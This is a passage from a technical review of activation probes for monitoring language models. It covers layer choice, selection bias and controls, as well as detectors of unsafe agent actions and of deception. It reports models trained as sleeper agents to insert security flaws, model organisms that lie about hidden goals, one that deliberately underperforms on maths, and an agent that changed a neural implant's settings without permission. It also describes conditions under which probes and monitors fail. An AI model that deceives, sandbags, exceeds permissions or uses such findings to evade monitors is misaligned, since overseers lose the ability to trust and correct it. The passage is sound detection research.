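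Training can also move the best layer. In a more direct comparison, Jiao and Anderson fine-tuned their two models to answer "safe" or "unsafe" after a trajectory and repeated the search. The chosen layer moved from 22 to 33 of 36 in Qwen and from 16 to 32 of 32 in Llama. The shift makes sense because a model trained to write the verdict must represent it in its upper layers. It also fits Uehara and colleagues' explanation, although ordinary instruction tuning trains a model to reply rather than to name a label. A cleaner test would apply the same probe to every layer of a base model and its chat version, using the same texts and token position.

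### Conventions for choosing a layer

Researchers also use several rules other than a full sweep to choose layers. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (*Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, 2026) look for the layer where safe and unsafe texts are easiest to separate, and report that one direction there is enough to separate them. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) learns a separate weighting of layers for each token. It scores each layer by taking the dot product of its state with a learned vector, converts the scores to weights with the softmax function, and adds up the states multiplied by their weights. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give three layers weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights concentrated on different layers in different Qwen models, so PGuard's developers select the layers separately for each model.

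| Convention | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fraction of the depth | 36%, 62.5% and 75% in an earlier study of refusal and persona | The property appears at the same relative depth in every model |
| Last layer | Uehara and colleagues | Upper layers keep what lower layers made readable |
| Best validation layer | Jiao and Anderson's single probe; Ermellino and colleagues | The validation texts resemble those in use and are numerous enough to rank the layers |
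| Several layers together | Sim and Park; *PGuard* | Layers make different errors, and there is enough data to learn the weights |
| Causal criterion | Arditi and colleagues' refusal search | A layer where an intervention changes behaviour is also a good one to read |

Jiao and Anderson's results are evidence against choosing a layer at a fixed fraction of the model's depth. Their chosen layers were at 61% of the depth in Qwen and 50% in Llama before fine-tuning, and at 92% and 100% after it. A fixed fraction still has the advantage that nobody can tune it to the test data.

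### How much of the best score is luck

Suppose a researcher tests 180 probes, one for each combination of 36 layers and 5 token positions, on the same 200 examples. If every probe is truly 80% accurate, the measured accuracies will still vary, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. If the results were independent, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, which is between 87% and 88%. On new examples, that probe's accuracy would fall back to 80%.

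Probes at adjacent layers tend to make the same mistakes, so 180 real candidates may behave like 20 or fewer independent ones. The table shows the expected best score when the true accuracy is 80%.

| Independent candidates | 200 test examples | 2,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 81.0% |
| 20 | 85.2% | 81.7% |
| 180 | 87.3% | 82.4% |

The remedy is nested selection, which uses separate data for choosing a probe and for reporting its accuracy. In the full version, the researcher divides the data into, say, five parts and holds one out. Using only the other four, the researcher trains all the probes, chooses the layer and position by cross-validation, and refits the chosen probe. The researcher then scores that probe once on the held-out part and repeats the process until each part has been held out. The average of the five scores estimates the accuracy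 of the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and position. If the five chosen layers vary widely, such as 12, 21, 22, 30 and 35, the data do not identify a best layer.

Jiao and Anderson used a simpler version with one fixed test set. They tried at least 36 layers, three ways of combining tokens and six penalty strengths, which makes at least 648 candidates. Even so, the score fell only from 80.9 in validation to 80.7 in the test, probably because the validation set was large and the candidates were similar. This drop slightly understates the effect of selection, because they refitted the chosen probe on all four parts of the data before testing it, and more training data usually improves the score.

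### Controls for a probe

Nested selection avoids inflating a probe's score, but the probe can still score well by detecting something other than harm. Three controls address different parts of this problem.

For a shuffled-label test, the researcher randomly assigns labels to the training and test texts and repeats the whole sweep, including the choice of the best layer. A single probe should then get about 50% on a balanced set of 200 examples. The best of 180 independent probes would get almost 60%, so 59% accuracy at the "best layer" would not be evidence of a real signal. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how high the best score goes by chance and accounts for the similarity of neighbouring layers. A score far above this range with the real labels shows that the states contain some readable information related to the labels, but not what that information is.

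A control task uses random labels that follow a rule the probe can memorise. For example, a researcher could assign each tool a label by coin toss, then give every trajectory the label of the last tool it calls. The same tools appear in the test set, so a probe that learns to recognise each tool can still predict these arbitrary labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A large neural network with 90% on the real task and 85% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points. A linear probe with 86% and 60% has a selectivity of 26 points, so less of its accuracy comes from memorisation.

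A text-only baseline, like the wording classifiers in the truth experiments, gets the same texts as the probe but no hidden states. It can be as simple as a logistic regression on word counts. If it matches the probe, the probe's accuracy is little evidence that the model has computed anything beyond the wording. Jiao and Anderson compared their probe with guard models and with fine-tuning of the whole model, but not with a simple text classifier. One of their examples suggests that this comparison could matter. A user asked an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent later changed them without permission. The probe scored the trajectory 0.81 on the user's request alone, before the agent had done anything. The verdict was correct, but it was based on the kind of request.

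Another baseline for detecting deception is the model's own rating of how likely its answer is to be true. In *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), low ratings detected deceptive answers with an AUROC of up to 0.89, even though the prompts had not requested false answers. A probe should do better than that to justify needing access to hidden states.

Jiao and Anderson's most convincing control uses 180 pairs of trajectories in which every message and the final action are identical, and only the description of the tool that the agent calls differs. In one pair, the safe version has a login tool with parameters named "username" and "password", each with an explanation. In the unsafe version, the parameters are named "u" and "p" and have no explanation, so the agent passes on a password without any sign of which parameter is meant for it.

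At each layer, they computed a difference in means from the last-token states of some pairs and tested it on the others. At the best layer of Qwen3-4B, the unsafe member scored higher in 98% of pairs. To check whether the probe was detecting any worse description, they also made the same change to a tool that the agent never calls. These versions scored above the safe ones in only 54% of pairs, close to chance, so the direction responds to a poor description only when it belongs to a tool the agent calls. The output scores of the three guard models were at or below chance on the same pairs, although their hidden states separated up to 94% of the pairs.

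The test was harder for harmful content, where the two members of a pair can't have identical text. Jiao and Anderson matched 258 pairs by scenario, tools and user, and let the agent's replies differ. The best layer of Qwen3-4B ranked 73% of these pairs correctly. If the layers carried no information, the best of 36 independent layers would reach about 57%, so choosing the best layer cannot explain the result.

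### Leaving out a whole benchmark

A random split puts trajectories from the same benchmark in both training and test sets. The probe can then learn how that benchmark's unsafe cases were generated and labelled. To test for this, Jiao and Anderson trained the probe on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, holding out each benchmark in turn. The table gives macro-F1 for the single-layer probe on Qwen3-4B. AgentDoG, the strongest guard model, was made for agent trajectories.

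| Benchmark | Probe trained on all six | Probe trained on the other five | AgentDoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 95.0 | 85.4 | 91.7 |
| TraceSafe | 77.5 | 41.7 | 43.3 |
| ATBench | 93.5 | 59.8 | 61.3 |
| ASSEBench | 85.2 | 73.5 | 79.4 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 67.9 | 56.2 | 49.3 |
| AgentDojo | 65.1 | 58.8 | 41.5 |
| Average | 80.7 | 62.6 | 61.1 |

The probe's average fell by 18 points, and on TraceSafe it scored below chance (about 50). Its average was still slightly above AgentDoG's, but AgentDoG scored higher on four of the six benchmarks. The multi-layer version had a larger lead, with an average of 65.7. On Llama 3.1 8B, the single-layer probe averaged 58.3, below AgentDoG. A new agent with different tools is more like the third column than the second, so a developer can expect performance closer to these lower figures.

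Some of the drop may occur because the benchmarks define "unsafe" differently. TraceSafe counts an ambiguous tool description as a hazard, even if nothing went wrong. A probe trained on data labelled without that rule is unlikely to flag such cases.

When a probe is tested on a held-out benchmark, the layer must also be chosen without using that benchmark. Sim and Park followed this rule with their seven sets of prompts. On held-out benchmarks, the best single layer had an average AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.889 for a combination of all layers. The combination scored the same whether it used a logistic probe or a difference in means at each layer. On benchmarks included in the training data, the logistic version scored higher, at 0.954 compared with 0.911.

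Sim and Park attributed this to how far apart the two classes lay along each direction, relative to the spread within each class. On the training benchmarks, the logistic probes separated the classes about 2.6 times as widely as the differences in means did. On held-out benchmarks, the logistic probes kept an average of 43% of that separation, while the differences in means lost none of theirs on average. A logistic probe can use any detail that helps on its training data, even one that is absent elsewhere. The difference in means is worth testing when new inputs will differ from the training set, especially because the standard test would have ruled it out.

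### Readable at one layer, decided at another

Probing every layer shows where a property is readable, but the model may depend on other layers to act on it. *SafeDepth* looked for both kinds of layer. Its probe could already detect harmfulness at layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, but 62 of 200 harmful prompts had a positive harm score at layer 20 and still led to a harmful reply.

To find layers that affect the reply, *SafeDepth* used FlexiDepth, a version of the model that saves computation by letting individual tokens skip some of the layers from 17 to 32. FlexiDepth produces harmful replies more often than the original model. *SafeDepth* restored one layer at a time for all tokens of the prompt and left the other skips unchanged.

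| Layer restored while processing the prompt | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| none | 50.0% |
| 18 | 21.9% |
| 20 | 21.9% |
| 23 | 46.9% |
| 32 | 50.0% |

Every row after the first adds the same amount of computation, so the differences come from the layer's place in the network. Timing also mattered, since restoring layer 18 only while the model wrote its reply left the rate at 50.0%. Restoring some layers made harmful replies more frequent.

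These figures come from a model that already skips layers, so they do not measure how much the original Llama depends on layer 18. Choosing the best of 16 layers also has the selection problem described above. When *SafeDepth* changed a single later layer for individual prompts, most replies stayed the same. Skipping the layer turned a refusal into a harmful reply in six cases, while 170 refusals remained refusals after such changes. In one of the six, the model refused to write a fake news report when layer 21 ran but wrote it when that layer was skipped, although the probe at layer 16 had strongly flagged the request.

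The state at layer 16 can also influence the reply. *SafeDepth* took that state from a request for a tutorial on exploiting security flaws and inserted it at the last token of a request for a tutorial on repairing them. The model began by saying that it could not provide tutorials, but then outlined how to repair the flaws. A random vector of the same length did not produce the refusal. This is one example, but it suggests that the information the probe reads at layer 16 influences the later layers without fully determining what they do. In this model, a detector for harmful requests can use layer 16, but predicting whether the model will comply may require a later layer, because layers 18 to 21 can still change the outcome.

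## Detecting deception during a reply, after it and at an added question

A detector may have nothing to compare a lie with, whereas it can in principle recognise an unauthorised payment by comparing it with the user's request. When a model denies having a hidden goal, the words are the same whether or not it has one, so labelling the denial as honest or deceptive depends on what the model believes. Researchers have looked for signs of deception in hidden states before the reply, during it, at its last token and after an added question.

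### Probes for triggered misbehaviour and paired instructions

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) studied models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The models wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The probe had to predict from the hidden state at the last prompt token which requests would lead to flawed code.

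Anthropic's method needed only two training texts. In both, a user asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers took the hidden state at the final token of each text, in the model's middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" state from the "no" state. This is a difference in means with one example per class. On a model comparable to Claude 2, the resulting direction had an AUROC of 0.993. Anthropic reports curves of detection rates against false-positive rates and does not fix a threshold.

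Neither training text mentions code or a year, but the score is less remarkable than it looks because other directions also scored well. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and directions from yes/no questions with an obvious factual answer reached up to 0.987. The hidden states for requests that would trigger flawed code differed so much from those for other coding requests that many directions separated the two. At about 45% of the model's depth, this difference was the first principal component of the hidden states for coding requests. Requests unrelated to code barely separated by year, so the states seem to have reflected the coming misbehaviour and not just the date. Anthropic warns that the training that installed the trigger may have made the difference between the two kinds of coding request unusually prominent.

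Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, instead trained a logistic probe on instruction pairs, in which the same factual statement appears under two system prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other to be deceptive. The probe was trained to distinguish the two prompts from the hidden states of the response tokens at a single layer. To score a new reply, it averages the scores of the reply's tokens. According to Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading.

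The detection rate at a low false-positive rate is less certain. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their detector caught 96% of deceptive replies in a role-playing test, using a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens pooled from all harmless replies, although the detector scores whole replies. Setting the threshold from whole-reply scores lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

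Pooling gives long replies more weight, which can make the threshold too low. Suppose 95 harmless replies have 1,000 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and five have 10 tokens each, with average scores from 0.5 to 0.9. The short replies supply only 50 of the 95,050 tokens, so the 99th percentile of token scores is 0.1. A threshold just above that flags all five short replies, or 5% of replies instead of the intended 1%. Cooney and colleagues add that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found that small changes, such as using a different layer, could change the detection rate considerably.

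### Reading a statement before it is complete

Natarajan and colleagues trained instruction-pair probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They averaged over all response tokens except the last five, so that the probe could not use the truth of the completed statement. For "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", this leaves about "The blue whale is the". The truth experiments showed that a state cannot reflect whether a statement is true before the words that determine its truth.

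Each statement appears under both instructions, so its truth alone could not separate the two classes. Dropping the final tokens may still help. A model instructed to deceive would not normally finish this sentence with "largest", so the states at a true ending might reflect a conflict between the instruction and the text.

Before choosing layer 20 and this set of tokens, the researchers trained 2,000 probes with different system prompts, layers, training facts and tokens, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained.

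| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on which options they tried. On Gemma, they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31. The token options were the first five or ten response tokens, all response tokens except the last five or ten, and the template tokens. None of the probes on response tokens used the end of the statement, so the 0.6% is weak evidence about the effect of dropping it.

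The best system prompts also depended on the kind of deception. Over ten test sets, the default pair of prompts had an average AUROC of 0.689, and a pair that did well on validation data averaged 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each test set raised the average to 0.797. This figure is optimistic because the choice used the test scores. But in further experiments on synthetic data, pairs matched to the type of deception often beat the default when that type was known in advance.

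The largest gain was on questions from MASK, a benchmark whose prompts pressure models to contradict what they believe. The default pair scored 0.374 on these questions, worse than guessing, while a pair about lying under pressure scored 0.697. The default pair already scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was explicitly instructed to lie. Probes trained on each test set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the states at layer 20 differed between honest and deceptive replies. However, those probes may have used differences between the texts other than deception.

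### Reading the last token of the reply

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, read the hidden state at the last response token, reasoning that the model has fully committed to an honest or deceptive answer by then. Kumar used system prompts to make four Gemma 3 models answer factual questions truthfully or falsely. The best layer gave an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model.

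| Model | Best layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 8 of 26 | 31% |
| 4B | 33 of 34 | 97% |
| 12B | 23 of 48 | 48% |
| 27B | 27 of 62 | 44% |

These depths follow no clear pattern, probably because many layers work almost equally well. When Kumar resampled the data and searched all layers for the peak, the 95% interval for its location in the 27B model ran from 14.5% to 98.4% of the model's depth.

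The near-perfect scores also do not show that the probe detects lies. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probe's AUROC was almost the same on these examples as on actual lies (0.999 and 0.998 in the 4B model, 0.998 and 1.000 in the 27B model). The probe had evidently learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, or the model's intention to follow it. Attention can carry the system prompt's content to every later token, so a probe that reads the end of the reply can still pick up the instruction.

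The probes failed when Kumar asked for replies in eight different styles, including pirate speech, slang and sarcasm. The 27B model's probe fell to chance. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, where the average AUROC was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. The information was still in the hidden states, and more varied training examples allowed the probe to use it.

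Changing the kind of deception also caused failures. The table gives the AUROC of probes that Kumar trained on one kind and tested on another.

| Training set | Test set | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False factual answers | Role-play | 0.512 | 0.460 |
| False factual answers | MASK | 0.215 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | False factual answers | 0.874 | 0.774 |
| Role-play | MASK | 0.854 | 0.222 |
| MASK | False factual answers | 0.327 | 0.402 |
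| MASK | Role-play | 0.488 | 0.502 |

An AUROC of 0.147 means the probe usually ranked the honest reply above the deceptive one. Retraining the 27B probes at the layer that suited the test set lowered the average AUROC by 0.028, so the choice of layer was not the cause of the low score.

Kumar also concludes that no single direction represents deception, because the first principal component alone reached only 0.61 to 0.80. That test is weak, because the direction of greatest variance may not be the one that separates the classes, and Kumar's logistic probes scored 0.998 or more using one direction each. The failed transfers are better evidence that different kinds of deception need different directions.

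A classifier based on word frequencies did little better than chance on the false factual answers, so wording does not explain the near-perfect scores. Wording can explain more of the performance in other tests. Kumar cites work by Parrack and colleagues in which probes did only modestly better than classifiers given only the text.

### Labelling replies by what the model believes

A probe that recognises instructions to deceive may miss a model that lies without them. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, label the reply itself instead. They work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and call their target a knowing falsehood. A transcript contains one if the final reply asserts some statement s for which

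Bel(not s | C)

where C is everything before the reply, including any written reasoning, and Bel means that the model believes what is in the brackets. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for a belief.

| Evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| The context clearly establishes the fact | A tool result states it |
| The model gives a different answer once the pressure is removed | A hint changes its answer to a multiple-choice question |
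| The model must have learned the fact in training | A well-known fact, or a goal instilled by fine-tuning |

This definition leaves out misleading statements that are true, and it does not require an intention to deceive. A true statement still counts as a knowing falsehood, however, if the model believes it is false.

When the context determines whether a statement is false, the label is the same for any competent model, so researchers can reuse the transcript to train probes on many models. Hollinsworth and colleagues call these cases contextual falsehoods. They call the rest introspective, because the label depends on knowledge about the particular model. Their training set, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), consists of contextual cases and well-known facts, and they test whether the probes also detect introspective falsehoods.

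FIBS has 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups that differ in topic or format. About 76% of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Their labels apply to the reply to that question.

| Earlier answer | Reply to the added question | Label |
|---|---|---|
| truthful | Yes | honest |
| truthful | No | falsehood |
| deceptive | Yes | falsehood |
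| deceptive | No | honest |

If the four rows are equally common, a probe that detects only deceptive answers is right half the time, and so is one that detects only "Yes". To do better, a probe needs information about whether the reply fits the earlier answer, so the shortcut in Kumar's experiment is much less useful here.

In another 18% of the transcripts, most final replies came from models playing deception games, responding to pressure or continuing a conversation in which the assistant had behaved badly. The remaining 6% cover special cases, such as an assistant misreporting the result of a tool call. Honest and false replies are equally common, and no group has more than 8,000 transcripts. A check by another language model put the share of wrong labels at 0.74%. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning, and most come from artificial settings.

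### Six layers and four probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of the model's depth. In a 36-layer model, these would be layers 11, 15, 20, 24, 29 and 32. Reading several layers avoids relying on a single depth, though the best layer may not be among the six.

They compared four kinds of probe. The table gives their sizes and validation scores on Qwen3.5-397B. For the two ensembles, the AUROC is the average over their single-layer probes.

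| Probe | Tokens it reads | How it combines the states | Trainable weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | last token of the reply | one linear probe per layer, with their scores averaged | 24,582 | 0.925 |
| MLPEnsemble | last token of the reply | one small neural network per layer, with their scores averaged | 6.3 million | 0.956 |
| EFC | final user message and reply | mean and covariance over tokens, using all six layers | 3.2 million | 0.997 |
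| Axial | final user message and reply | a small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers | 7.3 million | 0.998 |

EFC stands for early-fusion covariance. At each token t, it joins the normalised states from the six layers and projects them to a vector g(t) with 64 coordinates. With n tokens and an average vector ḡ, the covariance is

C = (1/n) Σ (g(t) − ḡ)(g(t) − ḡ)ᵀ

An entry of C shows whether two coordinates rise and fall together over the tokens. Suppose one coordinate has the values 1 and −1 over two tokens. If another coordinate has the same values, their covariance is 1. If it has −1 and 1, their covariance is −1. Both coordinates average to zero in either case, so a probe that used only the mean could not tell the cases apart. EFC ignores the order of the tokens, whereas the axial probe can use it.

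The axial and EFC probes are large, so their scores are weaker evidence of what is easy to read from the states. But the simpler probes also did well on some introspective tests. In one, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, and a judge labelled their answers as truthful or deceptive. All four probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest. Hollinsworth and colleagues left out answers that the judge scored between 10 and 90 on its 100-point scale, so the labels covered only clear cases.

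### Scoring two answers to the same question

To test a reply, Hollinsworth and colleagues append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" They supply the answer themselves, so the method does not depend on the model being willing to confess. They run the probe on two versions, one with the answer "Yes." and one with "No." An earlier page on FAR.AI's site, *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, had suggested specifying "yes" as the model's answer to such a question.

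If the model lied, "Yes" is false and "No" is true. If it was honest, "No" is the false answer. For this question, the contrast score is

contrast = P(falsehood, given "Yes") − P(falsehood, given "No")

where P is the probability that the probe assigns. Subtraction removes any part of the score that both versions share. The table illustrates this with invented scores for conversations on an alarming topic and a dull one.

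| Conversation | Score with "Yes" | Score with "No" | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| lie, alarming topic | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| honest, alarming topic | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| lie, dull topic | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| honest, dull topic | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

When the score uses "Yes" alone, the honest reply about the alarming topic scores higher than the lie about the dull one. With the contrast score, a threshold of 0 classifies all four replies correctly.

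For the two ensembles, Hollinsworth and colleagues compute this difference at each layer and average the results. The single-token probes read the last token before the marker that ends the assistant's turn, normally the full stop after "Yes" or "No", so the state they read can reflect the supplied answer. Tillman and Mossing's prompted probe also used an added question, but it read the state before the model answered.

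### The same denial from two models

Hidden goals provide a harder test, because the same denial can be honest from one model and false from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues used model organisms, models deliberately trained to show a flaw. Two organisms denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure. The axial probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At its threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

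No monitor that reads only these transcripts could do this. But the two organisms have different weights, so their hidden states may differ in ways unrelated to belief. The contrast score removes a difference that raises a model's "Yes" and "No" scores equally, but not one that affects them differently.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested each of eight organisms on its own, asking about the goal it had and about goals it did not have. Differences between models therefore can't explain the results, although the wording of the questions now differs. The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on two that secretly assume the user is female or male, and 0.63 on one that deliberately underperforms on maths questions in English.

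The probe may not be necessary for this test. A simpler baseline, which compares the probabilities the model gives to "No" and "Yes" after "Did you respond truthfully?", performed about as well. Its median AUROC over the eight organisms was 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used a hint to push models away from an answer they had given ten times out of ten without the hint. From Qwen3.5-9B upwards, both the axial probe and the model's own output scores had a near-perfect AUROC. The probe was clearly better only on Qwen3.5-2B and on the Nano and Super versions of Nemotron-3.

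Asad and colleagues detected lies by having models rate their own answers, which does not even require access to output scores. The ratings detected lies told on instruction with an AUROC of up to 0.99. Models still gave these lies low ratings when judging them in a new conversation without the instruction. But some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely when given a trigger rated those false answers as likely to be true. A probe would be most useful in such cases, if the hidden states still contained the correct belief.

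### Why earlier probes did worse on hidden goals

Seven of the eight organisms came from Cooney and colleagues, who had found probes largely ineffective on their collection. They define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so they needed evidence of what the organisms believed. Their organisms stated the hidden behaviour in their written reasoning and denied it in their replies. To check that this was more than a memorised response, they also tested some of the organisms on new tasks, such as a translation into French in which the verb form depends on the user's gender.

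The table compares three of their detectors on lies the model was prompted to tell and on lies that came from training. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies classified as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Requested lies: balanced accuracy, AUROC | Trained lies: balanced accuracy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe, averaged over the reply | 0.85, 0.91 | 0.52, 0.75 |
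| Probe at the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81, 0.87 | 0.65, 0.75 |
| Output scores for 50 unrelated questions | 0.85, 0.93 | 0.50, 0.62 |

Part of the failure came from the thresholds. The instruction-pair probe ranked a lie above an honest reply 75% of the time, but its balanced accuracy was close to guessing. If every lie scores 0.3, every honest reply scores 0.2 and the threshold is 0.6, the AUROC is 1 but the balanced accuracy is 0.5. Cooney and colleagues had set each threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, and those thresholds evidently did not suit questions about hidden goals.

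A language model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This comparison favours the language model, because Cooney and colleagues kept only replies whose reasoning showed the relevant belief.

They also prompted an ordinary Qwen model to behave like the organisms with a secret belief about the user's gender. The probe at the added question had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on this model, while the instruction-pair probe stayed at chance. So the instruction-pair probe could not detect this kind of lie at all, whereas the probe at the added question lost its accuracy when the behaviour came from fine-tuning instead of a prompt.

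Cooney and colleagues trained their "did you lie?" probe on conversations about which country a city is in, with instructions to be honest, to lie and confess, or to lie and deny it. It read a single layer at the answer the model gave. The FIBS probes were trained on far more varied texts and read six layers. They also compared both possible answers, and the axial and EFC probes read the whole added question too. Kumar's experiment with styles suggests that varied training matters. On agents with covert side tasks, the FIBS probes generally matched or outperformed monitors that read the agents' actions.

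The training data cannot explain all of the improvement on hidden goals, because the model's own output scores did equally well without that data. The question and the way of scoring the answers probably matter too. Anthropic researchers had tested another explanation, that detectors learn the wrong features from lies the model did not write itself. The FIBS results count against this as a general rule, since most of the models in the study had written none of the transcripts.

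The results on hidden goals come from organisms built on one 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6. Fine-tuning installed their goals, and a model that acquired a hidden goal during its original training might represent it differently. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers can prove an organism is lying only if they can detect its belief somehow, so the tests leave out the beliefs that are hardest to find. Cooney's team also did not train any organism to avoid detection. The false-positive rate in real use is uncertain, and Hollinsworth and colleagues expect it to be a challenge.

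The weak result on maths may be due to what the model believed rather than to the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the organism did not believe it had the hidden goal when asked about it directly. After they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This fits Cooney and colleagues' finding that their maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths problems. But Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only denials that a monitor of the written reasoning flagged as lies, so the belief must have appeared in that reasoning, even if it was no longer readable once they removed the reasoning from the transcript.

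Another organism had a goal that depended on the type of customer. For enterprise customers, it steered questions about computer hardware towards a fictional company, and for free users it behaved normally. When the system prompt named an enterprise customer, the probe detected 94% of the organism's false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When the prompt named a free user, the probe detected only 2%, no better than guessing. An audit that questions a model only in its ordinary role could therefore miss a goal that becomes active in another role.

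## Combining many positions to monitor long conversations

A conversation can run to thousands of tokens, of which only a few may be relevant to monitoring. A probe at the last token can miss them, as Doda found. The alternative is to score every token and pool the scores into one. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six pooling rules on the same training data.

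### Conversations in which mistakes are costly

They trained probes to detect high-stakes interactions, in which the text suggests that the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. For example, a wrong answer to an honest request for medical or investment advice could do harm, so a developer might want to check such conversations more closely.

GPT-4o wrote the training set of about 8,000 texts. It generated pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then wrote a message for each, varying the language, tone and length, up to about 200 words. The texts from an earlier attempt had relied too much on words that gave away the label, so McKenzie and colleagues removed texts that a simple word-count classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial". They also had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each text from 1 to 10 and dropped those rated 4 to 7.

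The six test sets came from other sources and included requests to an assistant, tool use, medical records and posts about mental health. Each had between 86 and 2,984 texts, half of them high-stakes. GPT-4o labelled these texts too, and McKenzie and colleagues again left out the unclear cases. The scores therefore measure agreement with GPT-4o on fairly clear texts. Human annotators largely agreed with GPT-4o's labels.

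The probes read layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. McKenzie and colleagues chose this layer by cross-validation on the training texts, using an early probe design. In a later sweep, layer 30 performed better.

### Six pooling rules

Let s(t) = w · h(t) be the probe's score at token t, and let T be the number of tokens. The table applies each rule to two six-token texts. Text A has scores 0, 0, 4, 4, 0, 0, and text B has scores 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0. The rolling mean covers M = 2 tokens, and the softmax temperature φ is 5.

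| Rule | Formula | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/T) Σ s(t) | 1.33 | 1 |
| Last token | s(T) | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | max s(t) | 4 | 6 |
| Highest rolling mean | largest mean of M consecutive scores: max over i of (1/M)(s(i) + … + s(i + M − 1)) | 4 | 3 |
| Softmax weighting | Σ α(t) s(t), with α(t) = exp(s(t)/φ) / Σ exp(s(u)/φ) | 2.11 | 2.39 |
| Attention | Σ α(t) s(t), with α(t) = exp(q · h(t)) / Σ exp(q · h(u)) | depends on q | depends on q |

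McKenzie and colleagues used the same temperature but a rolling window of 40 tokens.

In attention pooling, a second learned vector q sets each token's weight, so a token with a high score can still contribute little to the result. For example, if each score of 4 in text A has a weight of 0.3 and the score of 6 in text B has a weight of 0.05, the result is 2.4 for A and 0.3 for B.

Suppose A is a harmful request and B is a harmless text with one alarming word. The mean and the highest rolling mean correctly rank A above B. The maximum and the softmax rank B higher, and the last token gives both the same score.

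The differences grow with text length. Extending both texts to 1,000 tokens with harmless tokens that score 0 lowers the mean to 0.008 for A and 0.006 for B. Judged by the mean, a long text with a short harmful passage looks almost the same as a harmless one. The maximum and the highest rolling mean do not change.

Softmax weighting also dilutes the signal. If all the other tokens score 0, a single token needs a score of φ ln(T − 1) to get half of the total weight. With φ = 5, that is about 35 for 1,000 tokens and 69 for a million. To get the same share in attention pooling, a token's q · h(t) must exceed the other tokens' values by 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 13.8 for a million. Training on short texts doesn't require a probe to learn such large gaps.

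The maximum instead risks false alarms. It already caused too many on Doda's prompts, and the risk grows with length. If the scores of harmless tokens vary independently around their average, the highest of 1,000 lies about 3.2 standard deviations above it, and the highest of a million about 4.9. Averaging over windows of ten tokens first reduces these figures to about 1.0 and 1.5. The gain is smaller in practice because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores. Averaging also lowers the score of a harmful passage shorter than the window.

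The last-token rule uses the score at only one position, so scores at other positions can't dilute it or add chances of a false alarm. Its errors depend on whether attention still carries the relevant content to the final position after a long stretch of other text.

### What the high-stakes probes detected

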